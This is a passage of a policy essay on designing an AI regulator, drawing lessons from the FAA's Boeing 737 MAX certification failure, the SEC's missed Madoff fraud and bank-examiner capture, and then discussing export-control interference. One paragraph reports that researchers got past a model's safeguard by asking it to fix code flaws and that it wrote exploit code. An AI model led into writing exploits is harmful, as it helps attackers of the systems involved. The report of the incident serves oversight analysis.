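Amodei's model for an AI regulator is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies every new airliner before it can carry passengers and can ground any aircraft. The FAA's worst recent failure shows that a regulator needs more than legal power.

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. In March 2019, its acting head told the Senate that doing all of that work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion. By November 2016, the agency had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

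The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. In the early design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move that part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, repeatedly. MCAS acted on the reading of a single sensor.

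The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the low-speed change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. A jury later acquitted the only one charged. Boeing had also found that taking more than ten seconds to react to a false activation could be catastrophic. A House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this finding.

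On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS again and again until the aircraft crashed. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the fleet keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way. The two crashes killed 346 people.

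Delegation was only part of the cause. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary endorsed delegation in 2020 and considered the certification system effective overall. But the Boeing employees who checked the aircraft for the FAA reported to Boeing managers, who were rushing to catch up with Airbus. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other safety questions at Boeing's request. After the first crash, the FAA had the authority to ground the aircraft and an alarming estimate of the risk, but it chose to wait.

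An AI model can change after it has been examined. If an auditor certifies an agent that can only read files, and the developer then lets it install software, the certificate no longer describes the product in use. A regulator could require a new examination after any material change in what an agent can do, and require the developer to report such changes before they take effect.

In December 2020, Congress changed the rules for aircraft manufacturers' employees who act for the FAA. The FAA now has to approve each of them individually, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work or stop them from talking to the FAA. An AI law that lets developers' own staff, or auditors the developers choose, act for the government could include both protections from the start.

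### Seeing enough to judge

A company willing to falsify its records can fool an inspector who relies on them. The SEC received six substantial complaints about the financier Bernard Madoff over 16 years and examined his firm several times. He was running a huge fraud and had made almost none of the trades he reported. According to the SEC's inspector general, its staff never properly checked those trades with an independent third party, and doing so would have exposed him.

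An AI regulator could ask similar outsiders for information. A cloud provider knows how much computing power a developer has used, which would help reveal an undisclosed training run. Victims have logs of what AI agents did on their machines. The regulator can also run the model itself if it can confirm that this is the version the company uses.

Outsiders who work inside the company, often called embedded evaluators, would see still more. An evaluator who had been at OpenAI all year might have heard about the 27 June alert the same day, whereas the investigators came in after the Hugging Face attack. ARI wants a standing government team to do this work, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest American banks.

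However, examiners who work inside banks can lose their independence. In 2009, the New York Fed asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. He found that they had been too deferential to the banks. One person told him of seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job. People find it hard to remain suspicious of a company when they share a building with it, depend on its staff for information and may later want to work there.

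Rotating evaluators and limiting their later employment reduce this risk, and ARI proposes both. But an evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems, and rotation would move them on soon afterwards. Because so few people are qualified, a strict ban on moving between developers and the regulator could leave the regulator with nobody to hire. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making evaluation a career in itself, with scholarships in return for public service.

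Even honest experts with full access can't measure everything. Nguyen and colleagues note that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate for a model that keeps changing soon goes out of date. They propose certifying the developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead, and stating plainly that early results are provisional. This is sensible, but the product needs testing as well. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a company can have an approved process and still leave out a crucial fact.

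### Political interference

A government that can stop a dangerous model can also stop a model for other reasons. In June 2026, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch. The cause, by Anthropic's account in TechCentral, was that researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to read some code and fix the flaws, and that in one case it wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models from its rivals could do the same. It still had to switch off both models worldwide overnight, and restored them only after two weeks of negotiation for which, it said, there were no rules.

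The government may have been right about the danger, but without published criteria or a court hearing, nobody outside it could tell. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warned that officials could now use the same order against any company that became "inconvenient". A new standards body wouldn't remove this power, because the export-control laws would remain.

Under ARI's plan, an emergency order like this would have lapsed after three days unless officials had gone to court with evidence. To protect developers fully, Congress would also have to stop officials from using export controls to get around these limits. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both try to prevent the same use of other agencies' powers to suspend models.

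Courts are much better at cancelling a bad order than at making a reluctant regulator act. A president who likes a company can have its inspections delayed, and no developer will sue over that. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies and the right to bring cases when the regulator doesn't. For AI, some of that information could help criminals build weapons or steal a model, so a law would probably have to limit access to a few people with security clearance.

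Keeping more than one authority is a simpler safeguard. ARI would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones and enforce their general laws, whether or not a developer had passed its federal examination. If the federal regulator failed to act, the fifty state attorneys general, who answer to different voters, could still enforce state law.
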